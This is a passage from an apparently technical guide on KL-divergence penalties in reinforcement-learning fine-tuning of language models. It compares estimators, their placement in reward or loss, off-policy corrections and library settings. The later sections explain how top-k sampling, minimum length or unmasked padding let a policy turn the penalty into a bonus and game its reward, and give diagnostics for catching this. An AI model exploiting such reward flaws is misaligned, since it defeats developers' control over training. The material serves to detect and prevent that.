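Earlier log-ratios drop out because token t cannot change them. A loss that handles each token separately keeps only d_t. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) separates the same two effects. The direct derivative of a token's penalty treats the preceding text as fixed, and a second term accounts for how earlier tokens changed that text.

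Suppose a policy switches language in the middle of an answer. The switching token has a log-ratio of 0.5, and each of the next 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.1 because the reference model would have returned to the original language. k1 in the reward multiplies the update for the switching token by 0.5 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.5, while k2 in the loss, applied per token, multiplies it by 0.5. Both penalize the text that follows, but k1 in the reward discourages the switch 21 times as strongly.

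Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, while Tang and Munos find that token-level losses produce only part of that gradient. The results differ because Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, so their k2 is half the square of the summed log-ratios, (Σ_t d_t)²/2. Differentiating this multiplies every token's update by the full sum. Code that squares each token's log-ratio before adding them, Σ_t d_t²/2, multiplies each update only by that token's own log-ratio. A developer who replaces k1 in the reward with k2 in the loss has to check which version the code computes.

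Token-level k3 is harder to interpret. It sums forward KL gradients at each position, but the policy generates the text before each position. A forward KL for whole responses requires that text to come from the reference model. Tang and Munos note that this sum is not even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

Counting the KL of later tokens makes the update noisier, since the sum depends on everything the policy samples next. Subtracting the average KL of the other responses in the batch reduces the noise without adding bias.

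When the KL penalty is in the reward, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also affects it. Liu and colleagues recommend subtracting the penalty before any such rescaling, so that both terms are divided by the same number and β still sets the balance between them. But if every rollout for a prompt earns the same task reward, only the KL penalties differ. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels β and produces advantages of ordinary size, so a β of 0.001 affects that prompt as strongly as a β of 1. Subtracting the group average without dividing avoids this.

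### Shah and colleagues' comparison

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. In a small model of binary sequences, where they could calculate the true gradient, only k1 in the reward had low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward for correct answers and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The policy generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per problem. The main experiments used new rollouts for every update. The advantage was each response's reward minus the average reward of the other four, and it was not divided by a standard deviation.

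k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. k1 in the loss should have behaved like no penalty at all, but it often destabilized training. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper contradicts itself: the text counts the runs at 0.05 and 0.1 as stable, but the figure caption lists 0.1 and 1 as unstable. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused the instability, although its average effect is zero.

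k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave more accurate models. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Model | In-domain gain of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss | Out-of-domain gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
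| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so an improvement of 6.21% would raise a score of 50% to 53.1%. The pattern reverses between the two models, so it is hard to conclude that the correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy is also a poor measure of fluency, because a response with mixed languages or repeated sentences can still end in the right answer.

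The two stable configurations differed as the derivations predict. Forward KL from the reference model stayed lower with k3 in the loss, which minimizes a version of it, and the policy's entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues say that neither measurement explains the difference in accuracy.

Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss restores both parts of the gradient. In a shorter test on Qwen at β = 0.1, using either k1 or k3 in both places outperformed using k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 in both places gave the best out-of-domain accuracy, although k3 in the reward alone had caused collapse. The two parts must have the same scale to add up correctly, so the method would fail in GRPO if the program rescaled the reward but not the loss term.

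### Evidence from other experiments

Liu and colleagues found k1 in the loss harmless when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for about 200 steps on 7,300 mathematics problems. The run was almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty. Their β of 0.5 was higher than some of the values at which Shah and colleagues saw instability, so a weaker penalty does not explain why their run stayed stable. The choice of model may matter, since Llama was more fragile than Qwen in Shah and colleagues' runs. Both groups' results support the derivation that k1 in the loss has no useful effect.

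The same experiments compared k2 and k3 in the loss. With k2, the policy's probabilities stayed closer to the reference model's, rewards and response lengths varied less, and entropy was slightly higher. k2's larger coefficients for overused tokens would tighten the penalty at the same β, so the comparison does not show that k2 would still do better if β were tuned separately for each formula.

Tang and Munos saw much less difference between correct and incorrect gradients when the policy stayed close to the reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, and putting k3 in the loss gave nearly the same reward at a given KL as using the correct gradient. This result is compatible with that of Shah and colleagues, who used a β at least 50 times as large and measured accuracy on separate tests. Reverse and forward KL are almost equal for nearby distributions,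 so the choice between them should matter more as the policy moves away from the reference model.

In a second experiment, Tang and Munos started with two models that were far apart. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing reverse KL, with no other reward. Putting k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster, especially with noise reduction. A policy drifting towards gibberish is also far from its reference model, so these results are a better guide to that situation than the MATH runs.

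Researchers also disagree about whether k3 in the loss is a mistake. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of several legitimate regularizers and mainly criticizes GRPO's gradient for being biased when the rollouts are off-policy. Tang and Munos call it a bug because developers who use it intend to penalize reverse KL. Forward KL is a reasonable choice for preserving variety, but developers who choose it should expect less protection against improbable text.

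### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction for old rollouts

The derivations so far assume that the current policy generated the rollouts. When the rollouts come from an older policy, the errors change.

In the earlier version of the three-token example, where the rollouts came from a policy identical to the reference model, the gradient of k1 in the loss no longer averages to zero. It is −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three logits, so training makes A even more common and moves the policy further from the one that produced the rollouts. This may be why Shah and colleagues saw worse instability with k1 in the loss when they made several updates per batch. k3 in the loss still pushes the policy in the right direction, but its gradient is larger than the reverse-KL gradient, at 0.288 rather than 0.176 for A and −0.179 rather than −0.078 for C.

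*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the current policy assigns very low probability to a token that is likely under the reference model. The coefficient 1 − r is then large and negative, with no lower bound, so a single token can dominate the update. According to the paper, these noisy updates accumulate, lower the quality of later samples and destabilize training.

DeepSeek multiplies k3 by the token's importance weight, w = π_θ/π_old. The derivation takes three lines:

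w · k3 = [π_ref − π_θ + π_θ · log(π_θ/π_ref)]/π_old

∇(w · k3) = [−∇π_θ + ∇π_θ · log(π_θ/π_ref) + ∇π_θ]/π_old

= w · log(π_θ/π_ref) · ∇log π_θ.

This equals the gradient of reverse KL at that position when averaged over tokens from π_old. The coefficient no longer explodes, because w shrinks faster than the logarithm grows in magnitude. If the reference probability is 0.5, the old policy's is 0.01 and the current policy's is 0.001, the coefficient changes from −499 to 0.1 × (−6.2) = −0.62.

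The program has to differentiate through the weight w, because the gradient of w supplies E[k · ∇log π_θ], the part that a loss normally omits. If the code treats w as a constant, the coefficient becomes w · (1 − r), which still corresponds to forward KL. This matters even for fresh rollouts, where w equals 1 but its gradient is not zero. A developer who sees that all the weights are 1 could wrongly conclude that the correction changes nothing.

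DeepSeek introduced the correction along with other stabilizing changes, such as ignoring low-scoring rollouts that the current policy would be very unlikely to write, so the stability of its training cannot be credited to the correction alone. The correction also works token by token, so it ignores how each token affects later divergence.

Liu and colleagues propose a related fix. They convert the loss into its equivalent coefficient, multiply by w and apply PPO's clip. Their preferred version combines the KL coefficient with the reward before clipping. However, their formula for a separate KL term clips in the wrong direction, because it takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values and training then subtracts the result. If the coefficient is 2, w is 1.5 and the clip limit is 1.2, the unclipped value is 3 and the clipped value is 2.4. The smaller value, 2.4, is constant, so the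 penalty provides no gradient for a token that the policy already overuses and has just made 50% more likely. Taking the larger value restores the gradient.

An exact correction for a whole response would multiply the weights of all its tokens. If each token in a 5,000-token response became 1% more likely, the product would be about 4 × 10²¹. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this product by fitting a condition that the optimal policy must satisfy, instead of following the gradient of the average penalized reward.

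Shah and colleagues also tested delayed rollouts, using token-level weights for KL in the reward and none for KL in the loss. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic puzzle at three levels of delay and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at one, all with β = 0.005. As before, training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. In the tests after MATH training, k1 in the reward again gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss.

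### Settings in TRL, veRL and OpenRLHF

Training libraries often have separate settings for the estimator and its placement. Shah and colleagues list the following arguments for k1 in the reward, as of their 2025 paper:

| Library | Settings for k1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| veRL | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
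| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

Changing only one of the two settings can be dangerous. For example, a developer who moves the penalty from the loss to the reward but keeps the k3 estimator gets the combination that collapsed in all of Shah and colleagues' main runs.

In TRL, whether the KL estimate goes in the reward or the loss depends on the trainer. The PPO trainer subtracts each token's KL penalty from that token's reward and adds the task score at the final token. Tang and Munos cite TRL as an example of code that sums token-level KL losses, and they warn that it may have the gradient problems they describe.

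Option names and defaults change between versions, so testing a library directly is safer than relying on a list of its settings. A developer can run the three-token example through the library's loss function with every task reward set to zero and β set to 1, weight the tokens by the policy's probabilities, and read the gradients with respect to the logits. The gradients are 0.176, −0.098 and −0.078 for reverse KL, and 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 for forward KL. Three zeros indicate k1 in the loss, and a negative value for token A indicates k3 or k2 in the reward. A second test with a two-token response shows whether the penalty on the first token includes the divergence at the second.

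## How restricted sampling turns the penalty into a bonus

If a program samples tokens from only part of the vocabulary but scores them with the policy's full probabilities, the average of k1 can be negative even though the true KL divergence is positive. Subtracting β times a negative number adds to the reward, so the policy can raise its reward by moving away from the reference model. Top-k sampling, a forced minimum length and unmasked padding tokens can all have this effect.

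### Warnings and observed cases

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL warns that the library's `generate` method does not always sample purely from the policy. Under top-k sampling, the policy can flatten its distribution until its k most likely tokens have lower probabilities than the reference model gives them. The sampler must still choose among those tokens, so the KL penalty becomes a bonus. According to the FAQ, exploiting such a flaw is often much easier than learning the task, and the bonus can be far larger than the task reward.

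Exploits of this kind have occurred in practice. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes a TRL experiment that trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. PPO exploited some of the text-generation heuristics in Hugging Face's transformers library, and plots of the tokens' log-probabilities helped the developers investigate. This one example doesn't show how common such exploits are.

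A more extreme case, from the Hugging Face forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, is harder to interpret. A user training a small Gemma model to answer questions posted a warning from TRL's code that the estimated KL had reached −5,529.82, with incorrect generation settings given as a possible cause. The run then failed with undefined numbers. At a coefficient of 0.2, an estimate that low would add about 1,106 to the reward.

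Restricted sampling may not have contributed to that failure. In the same run, the ratio of the new policy's token probabilities to the old policy's averaged about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, when it should stay near 1. Top-k sampling alone would not cause this, because the program scores the same tokens under both policies. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure, and no one in the thread established the cause.

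### Why the average can be negative

Suppose the sampler allows only some tokens at a position. Let Z be the total probability that the policy gives them, and let q(v) = π_θ(v | s)/Z be the policy's distribution after rescaling over the allowed tokens. The sampler draws from q, but k1 uses π_θ, which equals Z · q. The average of k1 is therefore

E_{v∼q}[k1] = Σ_v q(v) · log[Z · q(v)/π_ref(v | s)]

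= KL(q‖π_ref) + log Z.

The KL term cannot be negative, but log Z is negative whenever the policy assigns some probability to tokens outside the allowed set. With unrestricted sampling, Z is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary reverse KL.

The condition for a bonus is easier to see after rescaling the reference model in the same way. If the reference model gives the allowed tokens a total probability of Z_ref, and q_ref is its rescaled distribution over them, then

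E_{v∼q}[k1] = KL(q‖q_ref) + log(Z/Z_ref).

The average log-ratio is negative if the policy gives the allowed tokens much less total probability than the reference model does, while choosing among them in similar proportions. Training starts with no bonus because the two models are identical and every log-ratio is zero.

Under unrestricted sampling, tokens with a positive k1 outweigh those with a negative one, but restricted sampling can remove exactly the positive ones.

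### A four-token example

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and top-2 sampling:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Policy | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Log-ratio (k1) | −0.568 | −0.143 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Frequency under top-2 sampling | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0 | 0 |

The policy has moved probability from A and B to C and D, and the true KL is 0.324 nats. The top-2 sampler draws only A and B, whose log-ratios are both negative, so k1 averages −0.384. The formula gives the same result. Z is 0.6, the KL between the truncated policy and the reference model is 0.127, and 0.127 + log 0.6 = −0.384.

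Over 50 such tokens, the estimates add up to −19.2 nats. At β = 0.05, the policy receives a bonus of 0.96, almost as large as a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With unrestricted sampling, the penalty would have averaged 0.81.

Under top-2 sampling k3 averages +0.116, so it turns the bonus into a penalty of 0.29 over 50 tokens. This is still only 36% of the correct penalty. The general relation is

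E_{v∼q}[k3] = E_{v∼q}[k1] + Z_ref/Z − 1.

The term Schulman added to reduce noise no longer averages zero. Here it averages 0.9/0.6 − 1 = 0.5, which makes the estimate positive but still incorrect.

### Limits on the size of the bonus

Under top-k sampling, the average of k1 cannot fall below log(k/V), where V is the vocabulary size, because the k most likely tokens have at least k/V of the probability. For k = 50 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the limit is −6.9 nats per token. Averages much closer to zero still matter. If the reference model assigns 95% of its probability to the allowed tokens and the policy assigns them 60%, with both dividing it among those tokens in the same proportions, k1 averages −0.46. Over 50 tokens at β = 0.05, the total bonus is 1.15.

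Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is top-k sampling with k = 1. In the four-token example it would always choose A, and the bonus over 50 tokens would rise to 1.42.

Top-p sampling has a tighter limit because the allowed tokens always hold at least a share p of the policy's probability. The average of k1 therefore cannot fall below log p, which is −0.105 at p = 0.9. In the example, top-p sampling at 0.9 would allow all four tokens, since the top three hold only 0.8 of the probability, and the average would equal the true KL of 0.324. But the limit applies to each token separately, so a small bonus can add up over a long response.

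### How the bonus affects training

A negative average penalty does not by itself make PPO flatten the distribution. PPO subtracts a value model's prediction from the reward that follows each token, and an accurate prediction already includes the average bonus. After this subtraction, the penalty in the example raises A's probability relative to B's, as it should, but the average gradient on the logits of C and D is zero. With unrestricted sampling, the gradient would be 0.212 for each, and training would make both less likely.

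At a single position, the penalty no longer counteracts a rise in the excluded tokens' probability. Something else has to cause the rise, such as an entropy bonus, which directly rewards a flatter distribution.

The bonus has a stronger effect on earlier tokens, because PPO credits each token with the penalties that follow it. Suppose one opening leads to 50 positions like the one in the example, and another leads to 50 positions where the policy matches the reference model. Under top-2 sampling at β = 0.05, the first opening receives 0.96 more reward than the second, so training makes it more common. With unrestricted sampling, it would receive 0.81 less. Under top-2 sampling, each further token at such a position also adds about 0.019 to the reward, which favours longer responses.

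These effects follow from the update rule if the value model is accurate. Real value models make errors, and these errors let the bonus affect the update in other ways.

An adaptive coefficient adds another problem. Ziegler and colleagues' controller lowers β when the estimated divergence is below its target, even if the estimate is negative. With a target of 6 nats and an estimate of −19.2, it would reduce β by 2% per update, leaving about 13% of its original value after 100 updates. This shrinks the bonus, but it would also leave the penalty far too weak once the developer corrected the sampling. TRL had such a controller until a rewrite removed it, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

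### Fluent samples from a damaged distribution

The rollouts can stay fluent while the policy's full distribution gets worse. In the example, a top-2 sampler never picks C or D. A's share falls from 67% to 57%, so the samples look slightly more varied, but nothing else visibly changes. If C and D are bad continuations, a developer will not find the problem by reading these samples.

The damage appears when someone samples from the full distribution. The policy then produces C or D at 40% of positions, compared with 10% for the reference model, or about 20 such tokens in a 50-token response instead of 5. Users who sample with the same top-2 setting as in training may never notice. These effects on the text are inferred from the probabilities, since Hugging Face's warning concerns the reward and the film-review experiment does not measure how the text changed under a different sampler.

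Restricted sampling can also hide bad text when the KL estimate is zero rather than negative. Suppose both models give A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3, and split the remaining 0.1 between an ordinary word and a piece of gibberish. The reference model gives the word 0.0999 and the gibberish 0.0001, while the policy swaps these two probabilities. Under top-2 sampling, only A and B can be sampled, so every sampled token has a log-ratio of zero, and k1, k2 and k3 are also zero. The true KL is 0.69 nats, and with unrestricted sampling the policy would write the gibberish at about one in ten such positions.

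### Minimum response length

A minimum-length setting blocks the end token until the response reaches a chosen number of tokens. While the end token is blocked, every other token is allowed, so Z is 1 minus the policy's probability of the end token.

Suppose the reference model gives the end token a probability of 0.02 at a blocked position, and the policy gives it 0.9 while keeping the other tokens in the same proportions. The average of k1 is then log(0.1/0.98) = −2.28 nats. Over 20 blocked positions at β = 0.05, the bonus is 2.28. The true KL at each position is 3.20 nats, so the correct total is a penalty of 3.20.

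Unlike under top-k sampling, the estimate has no lower limit here, so the bonus has no cap. This is because the sampler excludes the end token even when the policy gives it nearly all of the probability. When the end token's probability is 0.999, k1 averages −6.89 nats and the 20 positions together add 6.9 to the reward.

The FAQ in Hugging Face's documentation describes the opposite change, warning that the policy can give the end token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. If the policy in this example lowered the end token's probability to zero, k1 would average log(1/0.98) = +0.02, a small penalty. The forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* quotes a different version of the FAQ, which agrees with the derivation that the end token becomes very likely and the others very unlikely.

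The change again doesn't show in the rollouts, because they all continue past the minimum length. Without the block, the policy in the example would end nine out of ten responses immediately. A developer who wants longer responses can avoid this problem by leaving the end token available and lowering the reward for short responses. TRL has a similar option, `missing_eos_penalty`, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of responses that contain no end token.

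### Padding tokens

When a program generates several responses together, it fills the ones that finish early with padding tokens until the longest response ends. The policy did not choose these tokens, but code that includes them in the KL sum still compares their probabilities under the two models.

Padding is an extreme case of restricted sampling because only one token is allowed. The average of k1 is then log π_θ(pad) − log π_ref(pad), which falls without limit as the policy's probability for the padding token approaches zero. If that probability is 0.000001 under the policy and 0.001 under the reference model, each padding position contributes −6.9 nats. Thirty padding positions contribute −207 nats, which gives a bonus of 10.4 at β = 0.05.

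This exploit need not change the readable text directly, because padding comes after the response ends. Its main harm is that a bonus of 10 can overwhelm a task reward of 1. It also favours responses that end well before the longest one in their batch, because they receive more padding.

The version of the FAQ in *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* warns of this and recommends masking or removing the padding. If the program uses the end token as padding, as TRL's example settings do, the mask should keep the first end token and exclude only the positions after it. A mask that excludes every end token also excludes the real one, and the policy then receives no direct penalty on that token for changing when it ends responses.

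### Signs in the training logs

The clearest sign that the penalty has become a bonus is a persistently negative average k1, which TRL's PPO trainer logs as `objective/kl` unless the developer switches the estimator to k3.

Hugging Face's documentation for the trainer defines `objective/rlhf_reward` as the task score minus the KL penalty, so its average should be lower than that of `objective/scores`. If it is higher, the policy is receiving a bonus. The same documentation says that `objective/rlhf_reward` should keep rising when training works, but a growing bonus also makes it rise. In the four-token example, the bonus over 50 tokens would turn a constant task score of 1 into a total reward of 1.96.

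Other metrics can point to the type of restriction:

- Under top-k sampling, `policy/entropy_avg` may rise while the samples look no worse. TRL computes this entropy from the full distribution. In the four-token example it is 1.36 nats for the policy, compared with 0.97 for the reference model.
- With a minimum length, many responses may end as soon as the setting allows. If the end token has reached a probability of 0.9, about 90% of responses will stop at the first opportunity.
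- With unmasked padding, the most negative log-ratios come after the first end token. A plot of log-ratios by position will show this more clearly than an average.
- An average below log(k/V) per token cannot come from top-k sampling alone, so the developer should look for a blocked end token, unmasked padding or an error in the probabilities.

An adaptive β that keeps falling is also suspicious if the estimated KL is negative. None of these signs is conclusive, since entropy can rise and responses can shorten for ordinary reasons.

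The most direct test is to take a saved checkpoint, generate responses without sampling restrictions and read them beside the training rollouts. The developer can also compute the KL over the full vocabulary at a sample of positions. In the four-token example, this would give 0.324 nats, compared with a k1 average of −0.384. It would also reveal the hidden gibberish in the example where all three estimates were zero.

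### Clipping, absolute values and squares

Some libraries offer penalties that cannot be negative. According to Hugging Face's documentation for version 0.11.4, TRL's PPO trainer had four options: `kl` (k1, the default), `abs`, `mse` and `full`, which computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* lists k1, `abs`, k2 (also called `mse`), k3 and `full` for a penalty in either the reward or the loss.

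The table applies these formulas, and k1 clipped at zero for each token, to the four-token example. The last column gives the average effect on token A when the penalty is in the reward and PPO has subtracted its average. A should become more likely relative to B, because the reference model gives A twice the probability of B and the policy gives it only 1.3 times the probability.

| Penalty in the reward | Average, unrestricted sampling | Average, top-2 sampling | Effect on A under top-2 sampling |
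|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.324 | −0.384 | More likely |
| k1 clipped at zero | 0.555 | 0 | None |
| Absolute value of k1 | 0.785 | 0.384 | Less likely |
| k2 | 0.442 | 0.096 | Less likely |
| k3 | 0.324 | 0.116 | Less likely |
| Full vocabulary | 0.324 | 0.324 | None |

Clipping removes the bonus, but in this example it also removes the whole penalty. It also distorts the penalty when sampling is correct, because it discards the negative values that should partly cancel the positive ones. Clipping the total for each response instead of each token preserves that cancellation, but every response with a negative total then receives the same penalty of zero, however far the policy has drifted.

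Taking the absolute value or square of the log-ratio turns the bonus into a penalty, but it penalises A more than B because A's log-ratio is more negative. This is the wrong effect, since the policy already writes A too rarely. k3 has the same fault when used in the reward. According to Hugging Face, TRL's current PPO trainer offers only k1, the default, and k3. Switching to k3 would remove the bonus but risk the collapse that Shah and colleagues saw.

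The full-vocabulary sum gives the correct KL divergence at each position. When it is part of the reward, however, it can't favor one token over another at that position, because its value is the same whichever token the policy samples and subtracting the expected reward cancels it. It can still discourage earlier tokens that lead to positions with a large divergence.

The results are different when the penalty is in the loss. The next table gives the logit gradients under top-2 sampling. As before, a positive gradient makes a token less likely.

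| Penalty in the loss | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.227 | 0.173 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| k2 | −0.191 | 0.038 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| k3 | −0.263 | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Full vocabulary | −0.303 | −0.121 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

With fresh, unrestricted rollouts, the gradient of k1 in the loss averages to zero. Under top-2 sampling, it averages to the gradient of log Z, so training moves probability from the allowed tokens to the excluded ones. This is the most direct route to the exploit, and it does not depend on the value model.

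k2 and k3 in the loss make C and D less likely, so both give some protection. In verl, adding a plus sign to an option for the loss, as in `k3+`, applies k2's gradient whichever formula supplies the reported value. However, k2 and k3 cannot distinguish one excluded token from another. They push each one down in proportion to the policy's own probability for it, whether it is a sensible word or gibberish. In the earlier example with hidden gibberish, neither has any effect.

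In the example, only the full-vocabulary loss gives the correct gradient at every position, although the earlier text still comes from the restricted sampler. Another option is to score the tokens with the truncated policy q, which generated them. The average is then KL(q‖π_ref), or 0.127 nats in the example. It cannot be negative, so the bonus disappears, but it does not limit how the policy distributes probability among the excluded tokens.

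## Choosing sampling settings for training rollouts

Restricted sampling can turn the KL penalty into a bonus. A developer can prevent this by sampling from the policy's full distribution, or by truncating the distribution and applying the same truncation when the training program scores the tokens. Full sampling is simpler, but it lets very improbable tokens into the rollouts. Repeating the truncation keeps most of them out, but it requires extra storage and excludes part of the vocabulary from the KL penalty.

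### Sampling from the full distribution

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, in a version from July 2024, recommends these generation settings for TRL:

| Setting | Reason |
|---|---|
| `do_sample=True` | Greedy decoding would be top-k sampling with k = 1 |
| `top_k=0.0` | Turns off top-k sampling |
| `top_p=1.0` | Turns off top-p sampling |
| `min_length=-1` | Leaves the end token available at every position |
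| `pad_token_id=tokenizer.eos_token_id` | Most decoder models have no padding token of their own |
| `max_new_tokens=32` | Limits response length; 32 is only an example |

Developers who try other settings and see a negative KL should return to these and check whether the problem persists.

Later recipes differ on truncation. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training with rollouts from older policies, also turns it off, with a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a top-k of −1. The value that disables top-k depends on the software. An August 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Paper Index* includes a recipe with a top-p of 0.99, a top-k of 100 and a temperature of 0.99. This recipe sets β to zero, so there is no KL penalty that could become a bonus, but the truncation still makes the rollouts off-policy unless the trainer applies the same truncation.

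The risk of full sampling grows with response length. If tokens that make no sense in context have a combined probability of 0.01% at each position, a 50-token response has a 0.5% chance of containing at least one, and a 5,000-token response has a 39% chance. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for coding and other long tasks, warns that such tokens can disrupt reasoning or invalidate a tool call, ruining an otherwise successful attempt.

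Improbable tokens also become training targets. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a response with a stray foreign word reaches the right answer, the update makes that word more likely. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. This factor is nearly 1 for a one-in-10,000 token and only 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. If the word has no effect on the reward, failed responses will lower its probability as often as successful ones raise it, but a rare token may appear only once or twice in a whole run, too few times for these updates to cancel out.

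### Repeating the truncation in training

*DeepSeek-V3.2* calls its version of this method Keep Sampling Mask. With top-p sampling, it works as follows:

1. At each position, the sampler finds the smallest set of tokens that holds probability p.
2. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, draws a token and saves the set as a mask.
3. During training, the current policy computes logits for the whole vocabulary, and the program sets those outside the saved mask to −∞.
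4. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the excluded tokens zero and rescales the others.
5. The program divides the sampled token's new probability by the one the sampler used, and this ratio enters the GRPO loss.

The trainer has to use the sampler's mask. If it chose a new set of allowed tokens from the updated policy, a token in the rollout could fall outside that set and have a probability of zero.

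In the earlier four-token example, the policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.34, 0.26, 0.2 and 0.2, and top-2 sampling allows only A and B. With the mask, the sampler and the trainer both give A a probability of 0.567, so the ratio is 1 before any update.

Without the mask, training would also change C and D, which were never sampled. As with k1 in the loss, the average of ∇log π_θ over the sampled tokens is positive for the logits of A and B and negative for those of C and D. When A and B have equal advantages, the update therefore makes C and D less likely if that advantage is positive and more likely if it is negative. GRPO's advantages average zero for each prompt, but not at each position. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) points out that the expected advantage is positive on the way to a correct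 answer and negative after an error. After an error, training would therefore raise the probability of tokens that the sampler excluded as too unlikely. The mask removes this effect because it makes the average gradient zero whenever the allowed tokens have equal advantages.

Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 with a top-p of 0.97 and found the mask essential, because continuing to train the logits of excluded tokens could make a run diverge within a few steps. Reflection AI also saves and reuses the mask, with a top-p of 0.99.

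The evidence that truncation keeps text in one language is weaker. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p sampling with Keep Sampling Mask effectively preserves language consistency, but gives no ablation numbers. DeepSeek also rewarded language consistency in reasoning and agent tasks, so the mask's contribution is unclear. Microsoft AI used a similar reward, which fell by 0.0025 for each non-English word in the reasoning, up to 0.5. It found top-p sampling "similarly effective" against single, improbable foreign tokens, but also gave no figures.

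Top-p sampling at 0.97 can exclude only tokens with a probability of 3% or less. It can keep a rare language switch out of the rollouts, where a chance success might reinforce it, but it cannot exclude a switch that the policy already makes 10% of the time.

A larger p allows more exploration but, according to Microsoft AI, transferring the masks then takes more resources. A mask with one bit for each of the about 152,000 tokens in Beam's vocabulary takes 19 KB per position, or 95 MB for a 5,000-token response. A list of the allowed tokens is much smaller when only a few are allowed.

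Truncation during training is older than these recipes. In 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues introduced natural language policy optimization (NLPO), a variant of PPO that restricts the policy to the top-p tokens of a periodically updated copy of itself. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) varied the amount of truncation during training and included an option to turn it off. Without that option, runs could improve at first, but entropy, KL and gradient size later overshot.

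The mask has another drawback for repetition loops. If the policy gives one token a probability of at least 0.97, top-p sampling at 0.97 allows only that token. Its rescaled probability is 1 whatever its logit, so the gradient at that position is zero. In most of the models that Chen and Wang tested, the typical probability of continuing an established loop was above 0.9985. At 0.9985 per token, full sampling has a 5% chance of staying in the loop for 2,000 tokens, while top-p sampling at 0.97 never leaves it. Training can still discourage the less certain tokens that start the loop. These consequences follow from the formulas, and a single different token would not always end a loop.

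### Measuring KL with the saved mask

The trainer can apply the mask to the policy alone or to the reference model as well. For the four-token example, where the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the results are:

| Policy's probabilities | Reference model's probabilities | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | −0.384 |
| Rescaled over A and B | Full | 0.127 |
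| Rescaled over A and B | Rescaled over A and B | 0.022 |

Both masked versions remove the bonus, but neither penalises what the policy does outside the allowed set.

The two masked versions differ by −log 0.9 = 0.105 nats, where 0.9 is the reference model's total probability for A and B. This difference becomes important when the allowed tokens are improbable under the reference model. Suppose the policy gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.98, the reference model gives it one in a million, and the sampler uses a top-p of 0.97. The nonsense token is the only one allowed. Rescaling both models gives it a probability of 1 under each, so the measured divergence is zero. If only the policy is rescaled, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

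Leaving the reference model unmasked is therefore safer. Even then, the mask makes the gradient at the nonsense token's position zero, so the penalty cannot act on that token directly. It can discourage the earlier tokens that led to the nonsense token, but only if the penalty is part of the reward.

### Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. If the program samples at a temperature other than 1 but scores the tokens at temperature 1, the average log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, even without truncation.

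Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The true KL is 0.154 nats.

| Sampling temperature | Share of the less likely token | Average k1, scored at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33% | 0.195 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.154 |
| 0.7 | 23% | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 16% | −0.042 |

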